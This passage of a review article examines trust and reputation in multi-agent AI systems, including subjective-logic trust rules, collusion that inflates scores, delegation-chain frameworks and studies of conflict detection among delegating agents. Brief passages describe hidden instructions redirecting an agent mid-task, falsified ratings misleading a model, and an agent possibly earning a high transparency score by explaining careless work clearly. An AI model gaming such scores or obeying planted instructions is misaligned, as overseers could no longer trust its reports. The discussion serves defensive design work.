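A loop creates a similar problem. Suppose agent 1 has an opinion of agent 2, and agents 2 and 3 have opinions of each other. Agent 1's trust in agent 2 then depends partly on agent 3's opinion, whose weight depends on agent 1's trust in agent 2. If agent 1 has seen four successes from agent 2, and agents 2 and 3 have each seen eight successes from the other, agent 1's belief in agent 2 starts at 0.667. Including agent 3's opinion raises it to 0.733. Repeating the calculation with the updated belief raises it to 0.743 and then 0.744, with no new observations.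 Cutting the loop stops this but discards agent 3's opinion of agent 2.

*Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, Pope and Hayward, 2006) proposes a procedure for simplifying complex networks so that a program can analyse them. It removes the most uncertain paths until the network has a canonical form. An alternative is to split a shared edge into several edges, one for each place where it appears in the formula. This uses an operation Jøsang calls fission, which divides one opinion into two that would produce the original if fused. For example, an edge based on ten successes could become two edges with five successes each.

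In *Optimal Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic*, Jøsang and Bhuiyan compared removing edges with splitting them in a simulation and got equal results, which suggests that the removed paths were too uncertain to affect the results. But Škorić and colleagues point out that edge splitting doesn't work on networks with loops, where some edges must still be removed. Loops are common in networks of agents that rate one another.

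### Scaling the evidence

Škorić and colleagues trace these problems to a mismatch between the two rules. Fusion adds evidence, while discounting multiplies opinions. Their *Evidence-Based Subjective Logic* keeps the fusion rule but changes discounting so that it, too, works on evidence. Alice accepts a fraction g of Bob's evidence, where g depends on her opinion of him and lies between 0 and 1. If Bob's evidence is (p, n), she receives (gp, gn), which corresponds to the opinion

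(gb₂, gd₂, u₂) / (g(b₂ + d₂) + u₂).

The choice of g is open. It could be Alice's belief in Bob, b₁, or the square root of b₁. It could also be the probability b₁ + au₁, which gives unknown advisers the benefit of the doubt.

With g = b₁ = 0.6, Alice accepts 3.6 observations for and 7.2 against from Monday, and 2.0 for and 0.8 against from Tuesday. The total is 5.6 for and 8.0 against. Fusing first gives the same total, because 60 per cent of a sum equals the sum of 60 per cent of each part. Alice's opinion of Bob now only sets a weight, so it can appear in a formula any number of times without double counting.

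The new rule therefore works on any network without removing edges. A program can start from the direct opinions and apply the rule repeatedly until the results stop changing. Škorić and colleagues prove that the evidence about an agent can never exceed the total evidence in the direct opinions about that agent, so loops cannot increase trust without limit. They have not proved that the results always stop changing. In rare, artificial networks the results could oscillate, but adding the direct opinions in each round damped the oscillations in their experiments.

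Scaling evidence this way is not *associative*, meaning that the result depends on how the steps in a chain are grouped. Suppose Alice's opinion of Bob and Bob's opinion of Carol are both (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), and Carol has evidence about a claim. If Carol's evidence passes through Bob, he keeps 60 per cent of it and Alice keeps 60 per cent of that, which leaves 36 per cent. If all three publish their opinions, Alice can first work out her own opinion of Carol. Scaling Bob's evidence about Carol gives (0.5, 0.083, 0.417), so Alice accepts 50 per cent of Carol's evidence.

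Škorić and colleagues don't consider this a problem, because evidence flows in a definite direction, which fixes the order of the steps. That is true within one system, but two systems that group the steps differently would reach different answers from the same records. They also describe a version that restores associativity by making g proportional to the number of successes in a record, but this version ignores failures, and very little evidence remains after a long chain.

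The new rule also removes the limit that Jøsang's rule places on belief. Alice's final opinion of chocolate is (0.359, 0.513, 0.128), which is far more confident than the old rule's overconfident result. Cerutti and colleagues argue for keeping a limit. In their example, a military analyst receives data from sensors with a history of failure. If a sensor reports with complete certainty that a weapon is present, the analyst should believe the report only as much as he believes the sensor. Evidence-Based Subjective Logic doesn't meet this requirement. Škorić and colleagues reply that the requirement has no basis in the theory of evidence, because complete certainty means infinite evidence, and any fraction of an infinite amount is still infinite.

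The right position depends on how a source fails. Scaling the evidence makes sense if an adviser's individual observations are sometimes worthless, because a large set will still contain many good ones. If the adviser may be dishonest or broken, all its observations could be worthless at once, so a limit makes more sense. An agent that always reads the wrong column of a table fails in this second way. If g is 0.1 and that agent claims 10,000 confirmations, then with scaling the lead agent accepts 1,000 of them and its belief rises to 0.998, whereas Jøsang's rule would limit the belief to 0.1.

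Colluding agents can exploit the missing limit. Suppose agent 2 has one success and three failures with agent 1, so agent 1's belief in agent 2 is 0.17. Agent 2 introduces agent 3, and each claims 1,000 successes for the other. With g equal to belief, agent 1's belief in agent 2 rises to 0.995. Jøsang's rule would raise it only to about 0.25, even with the loop counted repeatedly. Škorić and colleagues note that an almost certain indirect opinion can overwhelm direct experience. They leave tests against Sybil attacks and self-promotion for later work.

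### Tests on synthetic and real data

Škorić and colleagues first tested their method on the seven-agent network, including the edge 4→5. Agent 1 had 400 good and 300 bad experiences with agent 2, agent 2 had 10 good and 5 bad with agent 3, and agent 6 had 5 good and 5 bad with agent 7. Each of the five edges between agents 3 and 6 represented 500 good experiences. Agent 7 had 10 observations for the proposition P and either 90 or 900 against it.

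| Method | Agent 1's opinion of P, with 90 against | Evidence reaching agent 1, with 90 against | Evidence reaching agent 1, with 900 against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jøsang's rule, with repeated edges | (0.024, 0.220, 0.756) | 0.07 / 0.58 | 0.01 / 0.66 |
| Jøsang's rule, canonical form without 4→5 | (0.014, 0.123, 0.863) | 0.03 / 0.28 | 0.004 / 0.32 |
| Evidence-Based Subjective Logic, g = belief | (0.095, 0.859, 0.046) | 4.2 / 37.5 | 4.2 / 374.9 |

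Under Jøsang's rule, repeated edges roughly double the evidence that reaches agent 1. Multiplying the evidence against P by ten barely changes the amount that arrives, and the evidence in P's favour shrinks. Under the new rule, the evidence against P grows tenfold and the evidence in its favour stays the same. An EigenTrust-like method gave a score of 0.401, close to the neutral 0.5, partly because it treats missing ratings as neutral. It gave only 0.501 even when every edge had 10,000 good experiences and no bad ones.

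These results show that the new rule behaves as its designers intended, but not that its answers are more accurate. Škorić and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments had no ground truth and so couldn't prove any method right. The example also shows how quickly early doubts disappear. With g equal to belief, agent 1's belief is 0.57 in agent 2 and 0.54 in agent 3, but 0.99 in agent 4, because agent 3 claims 500 good experiences with agent 4. If agent 3 had invented them, agent 1 would still be almost certain of agent 4, even though it only half trusts agent 3, its only source on agent 4.

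Cerutti and colleagues tested discounting and fusion rules against a known ground truth, although their study predates Evidence-Based Subjective Logic. Their own rules, which keep the limit on belief, gave expected probabilities that were almost as accurate overall as those from Jøsang's rules, and significantly more accurate in one case. The whole opinions their rules produced were closer to the truth than those from Jøsang's rules in all cases but one. Jøsang's rule can therefore be improved without giving up the limit.

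Škorić and colleagues tested the new rule on real data from Tribler, a file-sharing program, with 10,364 nodes and 44,796 interactions. They grouped the nodes into 200 clusters and treated data that a user uploaded as positive evidence and data it downloaded as negative. The new rule settled after 47 rounds when g was equal to belief and after 24 when g was the square root of belief. Jøsang's rule with repeated edges had not met the stopping criterion after 1,000 rounds, although the remaining changes were tiny. They could not test the canonical form because the network had too many loops. The new rule also carried more evidence across the network, which is useful only if the evidence is sound. The test shows that the method is practical on a network of this size, but nobody checked whether the users it rated highly were good sharers.

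### Reports from a common source

Evidence-Based Subjective Logic makes it valid to reuse trust opinions. Its proof allows the opinions that set the weights to depend on one another, but requires the final reports to be independent. If those reports share a source, the new rule counts that source twice, as the old one did.

Suppose an observer has ten observations in favour of a claim and shares this evidence with Bob and Carol, who each report it to Alice as their own finding. Alice accepts 60 per cent of the evidence from each, so she ends up with the equivalent of twelve observations, although the observer made only ten. If ten messengers did the same, she would have the equivalent of sixty.

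The error disappears if the reports name the observer. Bob and Carol then only affect how far Alice trusts the observer, and she counts the ten observations at most once. The method therefore needs a record of where each piece of evidence came from. If B and C in the revenue example both took 386 million from the same web page without naming it, fusion would count that evidence twice. The lead agent could use *averaging fusion*, which averages the evidence instead of adding it, but this would undervalue the reports if B and C had searched separately. To choose between the two rules, the lead agent has to know or detect whether one agent copied from another or both used the same source.

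### Is trust transitive?

All these calculations assume that trust can pass along a chain. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue in *Transitivity in Trust* that it often cannot. They define trust as one agent's expectation about another in a particular task and context, based on beliefs about the other's ability, its willingness and outside conditions. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) had already rejected the idea that a single probability can capture these beliefs.

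A patient who trusts a doctor, who in turn trusts a mechanic, has no reason to trust the mechanic unless the doctor is also a good judge of mechanics. The problem remains when the task is the same throughout. If John trusts Mary to organise scientific meetings and Mary trusts Peter to do so, John can rely on Peter only if Mary is as good at judging organisers as she is at organising. Falcone and Castelfranchi therefore make this an explicit condition.

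The reply is that subjective logic has always limited transitivity to referral trust for a fixed kind of task. Jøsang, in *An Algebra for Assessing Trust in Authentication Chains*, already separated trust that a cryptographic key belongs to its supposed owner from trust in an agent's recommendations. Jøsang, Marsh and Pope, in *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation*, add that Bob must recommend Claire to Alice. With these restrictions, the doctor and the mechanic do not form a valid chain.

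Falcone and Castelfranchi know of this distinction but still object that Jøsang treats distrust of a recommender as doubt about his sincerity, although a sincere recommender can be a poor judge. This is a fair criticism of how Jøsang interprets disbelief, but it matters less when the opinion comes from a track record. If the lead agent counts how often A's recommendations turn out well, bad judgement and dishonesty both lower the count. A longer chain is harder to defend, because A must then be good at judging other recommenders, which is a different skill from judging workers and would need its own record.

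The objection about willingness still applies under these restrictions. Peter may work harder for Mary than for John because he and Mary are friends, or because her confidence encourages him. Falcone and Castelfranchi accept that trust carries over more easily when the motive is general, as when a business serves any paying customer. Many software agents work this way, but an operator can still give some clients a better model or more computing time.

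Delegated work raises a related problem. Mary might ask Peter to handle registration for a meeting, then correct his mistakes and fill the gaps herself. Her good results with Peter partly reflect her own work, so John might get worse results if he hired Peter directly. Similarly, B's success with A may have depended on A supplying the right documents, and even an honest recommendation from A would not reveal this.

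Christianson (2013), in *Living in an impossible world*, makes a different objection. In computer security, people rely on trust when they can't know something for certain, so the less they have to trust, the better. If trust passes along a chain without their consent, they lose control over the risks they run and may not know about them. With subjective logic, Alice can see that a report is uncertain, but she can't tell from the three numbers which strangers Bob relied on.

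## Reputation in chains of delegated AI tasks

When agents delegate work, the lead agent may not know which agent made a mistake. If it asks A for a revenue figure, A may pass the job to B, and B may ask C to read the accounts. C's mistake then reaches the lead agent under A's name. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework that three Google DeepMind researchers published in February 2026, describes how such chains could work in an open market of agents. It uses reputation to choose agents, to decide how closely to supervise them and to limit what they may do. The researchers support the design with ideas from the study of human organisations and from computer security. They report no experiments, so nobody knows yet how much the design would improve a real chain.

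### What the framework asks of reputation

The framework defines reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history and trust as a private threshold that each delegator sets for a particular task.

In its simplest form, the history is a ledger whose entries nobody can alter. For each task, it records whether the agent succeeded, what computing resources it used, whether it met the deadline and followed its instructions, and how the delegator judged the result. Instead of a single score, the framework recommends a portfolio of credentials, which other agents would sign. A delegator with a legal document to translate could search for agents that hold a credential in legal translation from an issuer it trusts.

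Such an endorsement is only as reliable as the endorser's judgement. The framework's permission rules may require an agent that cannot judge others well to get an outside verifier's approval before it passes a task on.

The framework also proposes scoring how an agent works, with a transparency score for the clarity and soundness of its explanations and a safety score for how well it follows safety rules. These scores could expose an agent that reached the right figure recklessly, which a record of outcomes alone would count as a success. But according to the framework, the reasoning a model writes out does not always match what happens inside it, so an agent might earn a high transparency score by explaining careless work clearly.

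An agent gains authority as its record improves. A good reputation could earn it standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. For critical systems, such as those in healthcare, permission would last only as long as the task and might need a person's approval. A sudden fall in reputation would cancel an agent's access rights along the whole chain. This limits the damage a failing agent can do, but it also makes errors in the scores more harmful, since a competitor's false complaint could stop honest work. The framework lists such sabotage among the threats to the market.

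When the lead agent delegates to A, A to B, and B to C, each agent is responsible for monitoring the one it contracted. The lead agent has no contract with B or C, so it cannot easily monitor them. Instead, B checks C's work and signs a report on it, which might give a quality score of 0.87 and compute use of five GPU-hours. A does the same for B and sends all the reports to the lead agent with its own result. The lead agent then has to judge how well A supervises others. A signature shows who vouched for a figure, but the figure may still be wrong, and a short report leaves out most of what C saw in the accounts.

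Under the framework, no agent may excuse itself by blaming a subcontractor. Long chains also have *liability firebreaks*, points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human client for new authority.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose that a job has five steps and each succeeds 95 per cent of the time. If the job needs every step and the failures are independent, the chance that the whole job succeeds is

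0.95⁵ = 0.774.

The chance is 60 per cent with ten such steps and 36 per cent with twenty. Five agents with A's estimated reliability of 0.864 would finish the job 48 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that a check after each step catches 80 per cent of errors and that the agent corrects every error the check catches. An error then survives in 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 per cent, of steps, and the chance of success is

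(1 − 0.05 × 0.2)⁵ = 0.99⁵ = 0.951.

A single check at the end that caught 80 per cent of failed jobs would in theory do about as well, at 95.5 per cent, but somebody would then have to find which of the five steps had gone wrong before correcting it. This supports the framework's rule that a delegator should keep dividing a task until it can check each part.

The figure of 95 per cent depends on several assumptions, and some matter much more than others.

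| Change to the checked five-step job | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| No change | 95% |
| Second attempts succeed only 95% of the time | 94% |
| Imperfect inputs lower the success rate of the last four steps to 90% | 91% |
| The check catches 40% of errors | 86% |
| Agents always repeat their mistakes on the second attempt | 77% |

Independence between the five workers' errors matters less than one might expect. The unchecked chain would succeed on 95 per cent of jobs if all five workers failed on the same 5 per cent, and on 75 per cent if no two ever failed on the same job. Shared errors do more harm when the checker shares them with the worker. A checker that runs on the same model as the worker may overlook the same mistakes that the worker makes, and a second attempt by that model may repeat them.

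The multiplication also assumes that a job succeeds whenever all its steps do. *Trustworthy Agent Network* (Yao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system of agents can be untrustworthy even if each agent is trustworthy. A small error in one agent's output can grow as later agents build on it, and agents that each follow their instructions can interpret a shared goal differently. For example, C might correctly report revenue for the calendar year while A correctly compares it with a budget for the financial year. Both steps would pass their checks, but the answer would be wrong. Yao and colleagues call this a vision paper. Its argument is a reason to treat the calculated figure as optimistic, but it doesn't show how much to subtract.

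### Who takes the blame

When a chain fails, somebody has to decide whose track record should show the failure. Suppose three agents work in sequence on 100 jobs, each of which is to report a revenue figure. A searcher finds the accounts, a reader extracts the figure and a writer reports it. The searcher finds the wrong document in 20 jobs, the reader misreads 4 of the remaining 80, and the writer garbles 1 of the remaining 76, so 75 jobs succeed.

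Each agent receives a success for each of those 75 jobs. The table shows the Beta estimates under different ways of recording the 25 failures. In the last column, an investigator blames the right agent 60 per cent of the time and otherwise blames one of the other two at random.

| Agent | Actual success rate, given good input | Debit the last agent | Debit every agent | Debit the agent at fault | Debit the agent blamed, 60% correct |
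|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Reader | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Writer | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Debiting the last agent makes the best worker look like the worst. The lead agent would replace the writer and see no improvement, because the next writer would inherit the same bad documents. The rule does give the writer a reason to check what it receives, which is useful if it can access the accounts. If it can't, its best response is to refuse jobs in which it comes last.

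If every agent loses a point when a job fails, the scores measure the team rather than its members. Replacing the searcher with one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time would raise the chain's success rate to 93 per cent, and the writer's score on new jobs would rise too, although its work had not changed. Scores also fall as chains get longer. Agents that each succeed 95 per cent of the time would approach a score of 0.77 in an unchecked five-step chain and 0.60 in a ten-step one. Good agents would therefore avoid long jobs and unknown partners, making it hard for newcomers to build a record. If agents often change teams and the ledger lists who took part in each job, an estimator can partly separate their contributions by comparing the teams.

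Recording a failure only against the agent at fault gives nearly the right scores. The searcher's score is slightly low because it gets no credit for five good searches in jobs that the others spoiled. But the rule depends on correctly identifying the agent at fault. When the investigator is right only 60 per cent of the time, the gap between the searcher's and writer's scores shrinks from 0.19 to 0.08, and the weak searcher becomes hard to identify. A biased investigator does more damage than a careless one. If it tends to blame whichever agent handled the figure last, it brings back the first rule's distortion. The agents that supply the evidence may also have an interest in the outcome, as B does when it reports on C. Sometimes no worker is at fault, because the client's request was ambiguous.

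Under the framework's chain of contracts, the lead agent holds A liable for C's misreading, A holds B liable, and B holds C liable. If every client also records a failure against its contractor, one misreading lowers three scores. This is partly fair, because A and B should have caught the error, but it makes A look bad at reading accounts when its failure was in supervision. Separate records for work and supervision would avoid this confusion.

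Under the proposed framework, the worker puts down a deposit before it starts, and the client can challenge the result within a fixed period by matching the deposit. If automatic methods can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides. An error found later still lowers the worker's score. The accuracy of the scores therefore depends on the accuracy of the panel's findings, which nobody has tested in this setting.

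### Other grounds for trust

Because track records are easy to distort, a delegator may want something else to rely on. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares reputation with five alternatives that recent agent protocols use. The table applies the paper's six categories to the revenue figure.

| Ground for trust | What the lead agent could rely on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | C's own profile lists financial research among its skills | Nobody has verified the profile |
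| Brief | An accounting body has certified that C can read accounts | The certificate may be out of date or cover a different task |
| Proof | A tamper-evident log shows which filing C opened and which program it ran | Proofs can be costly and only work for checkable tasks |
| Stake | C loses a deposit if the figure is wrong | Somebody has to detect the error |
| Reputation | C did well on earlier tasks | Records build slowly, and collusion and fake identities can corrupt them |
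| Constraint | C can read public filings but cannot make payments | The limit contains the damage but does not make the figure right |

Hu and Rong conclude that none of these is enough alone. They would require proof and stake before any high-impact action, use briefs to identify and find agents, and add reputation as a further signal. Some protocols already combine several grounds for trust. ERC-8004, for example, has separate registries for ratings and validation. Hu and Rong base their recommendation on a reasoned comparison of designs and did not test the grounds against each other.

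Their main objection to reputation is specific to language models. A malicious instruction hidden in a web page or message can redirect an agent mid-task, however good its record. Proof does not have this weakness, but it can establish less than it appears to. For example, a log can show that C opened a particular filing and copied a number from it correctly, even if the filing belonged to the wrong subsidiary.

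A deposit deters cheating only if the expected loss exceeds the gain. If an agent gains g by cheating and the client detects it with probability q, the deposit must be larger than g/q. It must therefore exceed 1.25 times the gain at a detection rate of 80 per cent, and five times the gain at 20 per cent. Honest agents also lose deposits when they make mistakes, and Hu and Rong note that the method may favour wealthy agents.

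Reputation is therefore most attractive for tasks whose results no program can check, such as open-ended research, because the agent can't prove its work is correct and nothing reliably triggers the loss of a deposit. But track records are also weakest for these tasks. If nobody could establish whether an agent's past research was right, its list of successes only shows that its clients were satisfied.

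### Delegates in the TrustChain draft

Another way to deal with an unknown subcontractor is to derive its score from the agent that appointed it. *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol* (Iftode, 2026) specifies rules for this. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that individuals can submit to the body that sets internet standards, and it expires in December 2026 unless a new version replaces it.

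In TrustChain, both parties to an interaction sign a record of it, and each agent keeps its own chain of these records. An ordinary agent's score is the product of three factors between 0 and 1. Connectivity measures how well the agent's interactions link it to a few *seed* identities, which play the same role as EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers. Integrity is the share of its chain that is intact, and diversity rises with its number of partners, up to five. The formula counts interactions regardless of their outcome, so an agent can raise its score just as much by reporting wrong revenue figures as by reporting correct ones.

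A delegate's score is instead the score of the agent at the top of its chain of delegations, divided by the number of that agent's active delegations. In Iftode's example, Alice is a seed with a score of 1 and appoints Bob and Carol, who get 0.5 each. If she revokes Bob's appointment, his score falls to 0 and Carol's rises to 1. Every delegation expires within 30 days and can allow at most two further levels of delegation. It can also restrict the delegate to certain kinds of task, and a restricted delegate cannot pass on wider powers than it has.

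The division is meant to prevent an agent from multiplying trust by appointing more delegates. But it has the same drawback as EigenTrust's shares, because Carol's score doubles when Bob leaves even though she has done nothing. As worded, the rule also appears to count only the delegations Alice made herself. If so, Bob could appoint ten subdelegates and each would have a score of 0.5.

A delegate's own record does not affect its score while the delegation lasts. With the default settings, the formula takes a connectivity measure of at most 1 and divides it by 3, so an agent that is neither a seed nor a delegate cannot score above 0.33. Alice's only delegate would have a score of 1 on its first day. When a delegation ends, the delegate's score drops to 0 whether it served honestly until the expiry date or Alice dismissed it, so a client could not use these scores to tell a reliable former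 delegate from a bad one.

Under the draft's one strict rule on blame, a delegator's score becomes 0 if its delegate signs two conflicting versions of the delegate's own records, even if the delegator had already revoked the appointment. This gives delegators a strong reason to choose delegates carefully, but a competitor could accept an appointment and commit the fraud on purpose, losing only one disposable identity. Ordinary mistakes don't affect anyone's score. The two existing implementations pass more than 900 software tests, which confirm that the programs follow the specification but not that the scores predict good work.

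### How language models handle trust

A program could calculate the scores in all these schemes, but in practice developers may leave the judgement to the language model that runs the lead agent. In *LLM4Trust*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can follow the usual rules of trust. They generated small networks, typically of five participants with trust levels from 1 to 5, and asked eight models thousands of questions about them. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and all are older than the current leading models.

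Most of the models correctly answered that A's trust in B does not imply B's trust in A, and that trust on one task does not extend to an unrelated one. They did much worse at working out trust along a chain, where the right answer was the lowest trust level of any link, so links of 4 and 2 give 2. Without rules from the trust literature in the prompt, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered 16 per cent of these questions correctly and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 5 per cent, below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. With the rules, all three scored at least 98 per cent.

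The low scores show that a developer cannot assume a model will apply the intended rule unless the prompt includes it. The models may still have reasoned well, because the lowest-link rule is only one convention. Discounting, for example, weakens trust at every link, so a model could have had a good reason to answer 3 for two links of 4 and still been marked wrong.

Aggregating trust from several chains was harder still. The model had to give the range between the weakest and the strongest chain. The best general-purpose models reached 97 per cent accuracy with suitable prompts, but this fell as networks grew larger and denser. GPT-5 did better but took much longer. A short program can find these ranges exactly, so a model has little advantage here.

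Models may be more useful where no exact rule exists. Wang and colleagues also had them predict real ratings, including those that traders on two Bitcoin sites gave one another. With only three worked examples, DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched the best method that had trained on thousands of ratings, although neither was very accurate. False ratings easily misled it. On one of the sites, reversing 30 per cent of the ratings it saw cut its score of 61 out of 100 by 11 points, or by 22 if the reversed ratings were given recent dates. The model gave more weight to recent events, as Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor does, and the attackers exploited this. False answers in the three worked examples lowered the score by 36 points. A defence that filtered and corrected the input recovered 15 of the 22 points and 29 of the 36.

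A model's behaviour may also differ from its stated trust in another model. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) paired each of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 with a copy of itself. They tried to build trust through a short friendly conversation, a prewritten one, or an instruction that described an existing relationship. Then they measured trust with a psychological questionnaire, investment games, and a test of whether the copy could persuade the model to change its usual answer to a contentious question.

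Methods that raised trust on one of the three measures often had little effect on another, or lowered it. DeepSeek's questionnaire answers hardly changed after the trust-building, and it invested less when the stakes were high, yet it became much easier to persuade. All the methods made the models easier to persuade, although Buyl and colleagues used the same arguments each time. They counted any change of answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the models became less accurate, but the conversations had contained no evidence that the other agent was reliable.

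This problem affects any ledger that stores a delegator's opinion of the work, such as the one in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. If B chats pleasantly with A before reporting a figure of 386 million, A may accept the figure more readily and then record a success. A checker that never talks to B and sees only the figure and its source would avoid this influence.

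## Conflicting facts in delegated document review

A checker that compares one figure with its source won't detect that another agent has found a different figure elsewhere. When several agents divide up a set of documents, the lead agent usually has to compare their findings, and it sees only what the others pass on.

### From two figures to a contradiction

To find contradictions, a detector, which may be a program or a language model, extracts the claims from each report. It matches claims about the same subject, measure and period, and converts them to the same unit. It then compares the values, traces each one to its source, and keeps conflicting values until someone establishes which is right.

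The detector matches claims before comparing them because most pairs are unrelated. A thousand claims form 499,500 pairs. If the detector groups the claims by company, measure and period, and each group holds four claims, it has only 1,500 pairs to compare.

Careful matching also prevents false alarms. In the revenue example, A reports 412 million dollars and B reports 386 million. Suppose the company earned 92 million dollars in revenue in the third quarter of 2024 and 95, 98, 101, 105 and 108 million in the next five quarters. Its revenue was then 386 million for the financial year to June 2025 and 412 million for calendar year 2025. Both agents are right, but a detector that labelled both figures "revenue, 2025" would report a conflict. Different units can also cause a false alarm, since 386 million euros is 412 million dollars at a rate of 1.067 dollars to the euro. Ignoring units can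 also hide a real conflict. If A had reported 386 million dollars and B 386 million euros, the numbers would match although the amounts differed by 26 million dollars at that rate.

When a claim lacks a period or a unit, the detector should ask the agent for it, because guessing risks one of these errors. The detector also has to allow for rounding. A figure of 390 million, rounded to the nearest ten million, is compatible with 386 million.

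False alarms can easily outnumber real conflicts. Suppose one matched pair in a hundred conflicts, and the detector flags 90 per cent of those pairs and 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 pairs, it flags nine real conflicts and about fifty false ones, so only 15 per cent of its alarms are correct. No detector of this kind can find an error that A and B both make, because then their figures agree.

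To trace a claim, the lead agent needs to know who wrote it, from what source and when. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists losing these details as a typical failure of memory shared by several agents. The source may explain why two figures differ. If the company first published 412 million and later restated it as 386 million, the older figure is out of date and the conflict is resolved. *LatticeMind* (2026) proposes storing a status with each claim to show whether it is currently preferred, contested or superseded. In its example, one agent has read a company's current approval policy, another has seen only an outdated note, and a third cites an outside report whose recent date is misleading. A rule that always prefers the newest document could pick the third agent's claim.

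The main reason to keep both claims is safety. *StateFuse* (2026) compared memories that preserve conflicting claims with memories that collapse them into one, and found the methods equally accurate on 282 questions that involved conflicts. But only the memories that preserved the claims kept the contradictions visible, and in a controlled test this made it safer for an agent to withhold an answer or correct it later. Storing both claims without marking the conflict does not solve the problem because, as *Governed Shared Memory* points out, agents that later read both have no principled way to choose.

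*Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (2026) tested a filter that screened each new claim before storing it by scoring how well the evidence supported that claim by itself. The filter failed, which the paper attributes to the useful signal coming from comparing the new claim with the one already stored on the same point. For example, B's figure may have a good citation, and the only reason to doubt it is that A's figure is different.

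### Seventy-three planted conflicts

*Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents get through these steps when they split the reading between them. It used eleven due-diligence tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work, in which agents review folders of documents and write a report on any warning signs. In each task, Zhang and colleagues picked five to seven numbers that recurred in the documents and changed them in some places, which produced 73 conflicts in total. The agents received the ordinary instructions, with no hint that the documents had been altered. To succeed, an agent had to point out the discrepancy in its report, describe it accurately and say that it needed reconciling.

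Three models did the tasks under three delegation policies. Without delegation, one agent read everything and wrote the report. With optional delegation, the lead agent could read documents itself, assign work to others, or do both. With mandatory delegation, workers read separate parts of the collection and the lead agent could not open the documents. Each model did every task twice under each policy, giving 438 observations per policy. Average spending was nearly equal across policies, so the delegating teams did not use much more computing.

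Zhang and colleagues tracked both values in each conflict through four stages: the documents that the agents opened, the reports that workers sent, the evidence available to the lead agent and the final report. Their main measure, *pair recall*, is the share of conflicts for which both values are present at a given stage, since neither value reveals the conflict alone. The language model Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the final report identified the conflict.

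| Percentage of planted conflicts | No delegation | Optional delegation | Mandatory delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read both values | 50.2 | 62.8 | 68.7 |
| Workers reported both values | – | 12.8 | 24.4 |
| Both values reached the lead agent | 50.2 | 54.8 | 24.4 |
| Both values appeared in the final report | 18.3 | 25.8 | 15.8 |
| The final report identified the conflict | 16.2 | 24.2 | 13.2 |

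On average, mandatory delegation helped the agents find the evidence but not detect the conflicts, though the effects differed between models. Most of the extra reading came from Claude Haiku 5.5, which read both values in 21 per cent of cases when it worked alone and 66 per cent with mandatory delegation. Its detection rate rose only from 15.8 to 17.8 per cent. The reading rates of GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna rose by only 9 and 2 percentage points respectively, and their detection rates each fell by 5.5 points.

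The fall in detection is also small in absolute terms, from 71 to 58 out of 438 conflicts. Chance could explain the difference even if the observations were independent. They are not, because the same conflicts recur across runs and models. The loss of evidence on the way to the lead agent, however, is far too large to be due to chance. With mandatory delegation, the workers together read both values for 301 conflicts but reported both for only 106.

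Optional delegation had the highest detection rate for all three models, but this is weaker evidence for delegation than it seems. The two GPT models used workers in fewer than half of their runs, and those workers reported both values for only one conflict in 146. The lead agent got nearly all of its pairs of conflicting values by reading the documents itself. Haiku used workers in every run, and its detection rate rose the most, from 15.8 to 30.1 per cent.

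### The handoff from worker to lead

A worker that summarises its own documents has no reason to mention a revenue figure that looks normal. The figure is notable only when compared with a conflicting one, which may be in another worker's folder. When the two values had gone to different workers, at least one was missing from their reports in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent when one worker had read both.

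Split evidence is fragile because both workers must report their figures for the pair to reach the lead agent. If each worker independently reports a given figure with probability q, the lead agent receives both with probability q². The observed survival rate of 27 per cent for split pairs corresponds to a q of about 0.52. Workers would have to report nine figures in ten for the lead agent to receive 81 per cent of the pairs.

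Zhang and colleagues then compared mandatory delegation with a single agent on the same conflicts. When one worker had read both values, the delegating team identified 38 of 111 conflicts and the single agent identified 25. When the values had gone to different workers, the team identified 19 of 190 and the single agent identified 36. Delegation seems to have helped when it gave one worker a smaller set of documents that happened to contain both values, and hurt when it split the values between workers.

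Even after both values had reached the lead agent, it identified only 17 per cent of the conflicts when the values came from two workers, compared with 72 per cent when one worker had supplied both. The two-worker group contains just 35 cases, and the groups are not entirely comparable. A worker that reports both values has often noticed the conflict already, so the lead agent may only have to repeat the warning rather than find the conflict itself.

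An agent can also miss a conflict when it has read both values. The single agents, which did not delegate, read both values for 220 conflicts but identified only 71. In a long review, an agent has thousands of numbers to remember, and it was not instructed to compare them.

Zhang and colleagues advise designers to give workers overlapping reading and to let the lead agent open the sources. Another possible remedy, which the study did not test, is to have workers return every figure in a fixed form, with its period, unit and location, so that a program can match the figures. Workers would no longer decide which figures are worth mentioning, but their reports would be much longer.

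Mandatory delegation combined three changes, since the lead agent had to use workers, could not read the documents and had to divide them up. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed to the result. The workers' own reading determined which pairs were split, so split pairs may just have been harder. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving agents identical evidence and varying only who receives it. They also chose some of the GPT-5.6 results to grade after the runs had finished, and set the budgets from spending they had already observed. All the conflicts were numerical and artificial. A contradiction between two descriptions of an event would be harder to match, while a real error in a company's accounts might be easier to notice because it would affect other figures too.

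### When the detector blames the messenger

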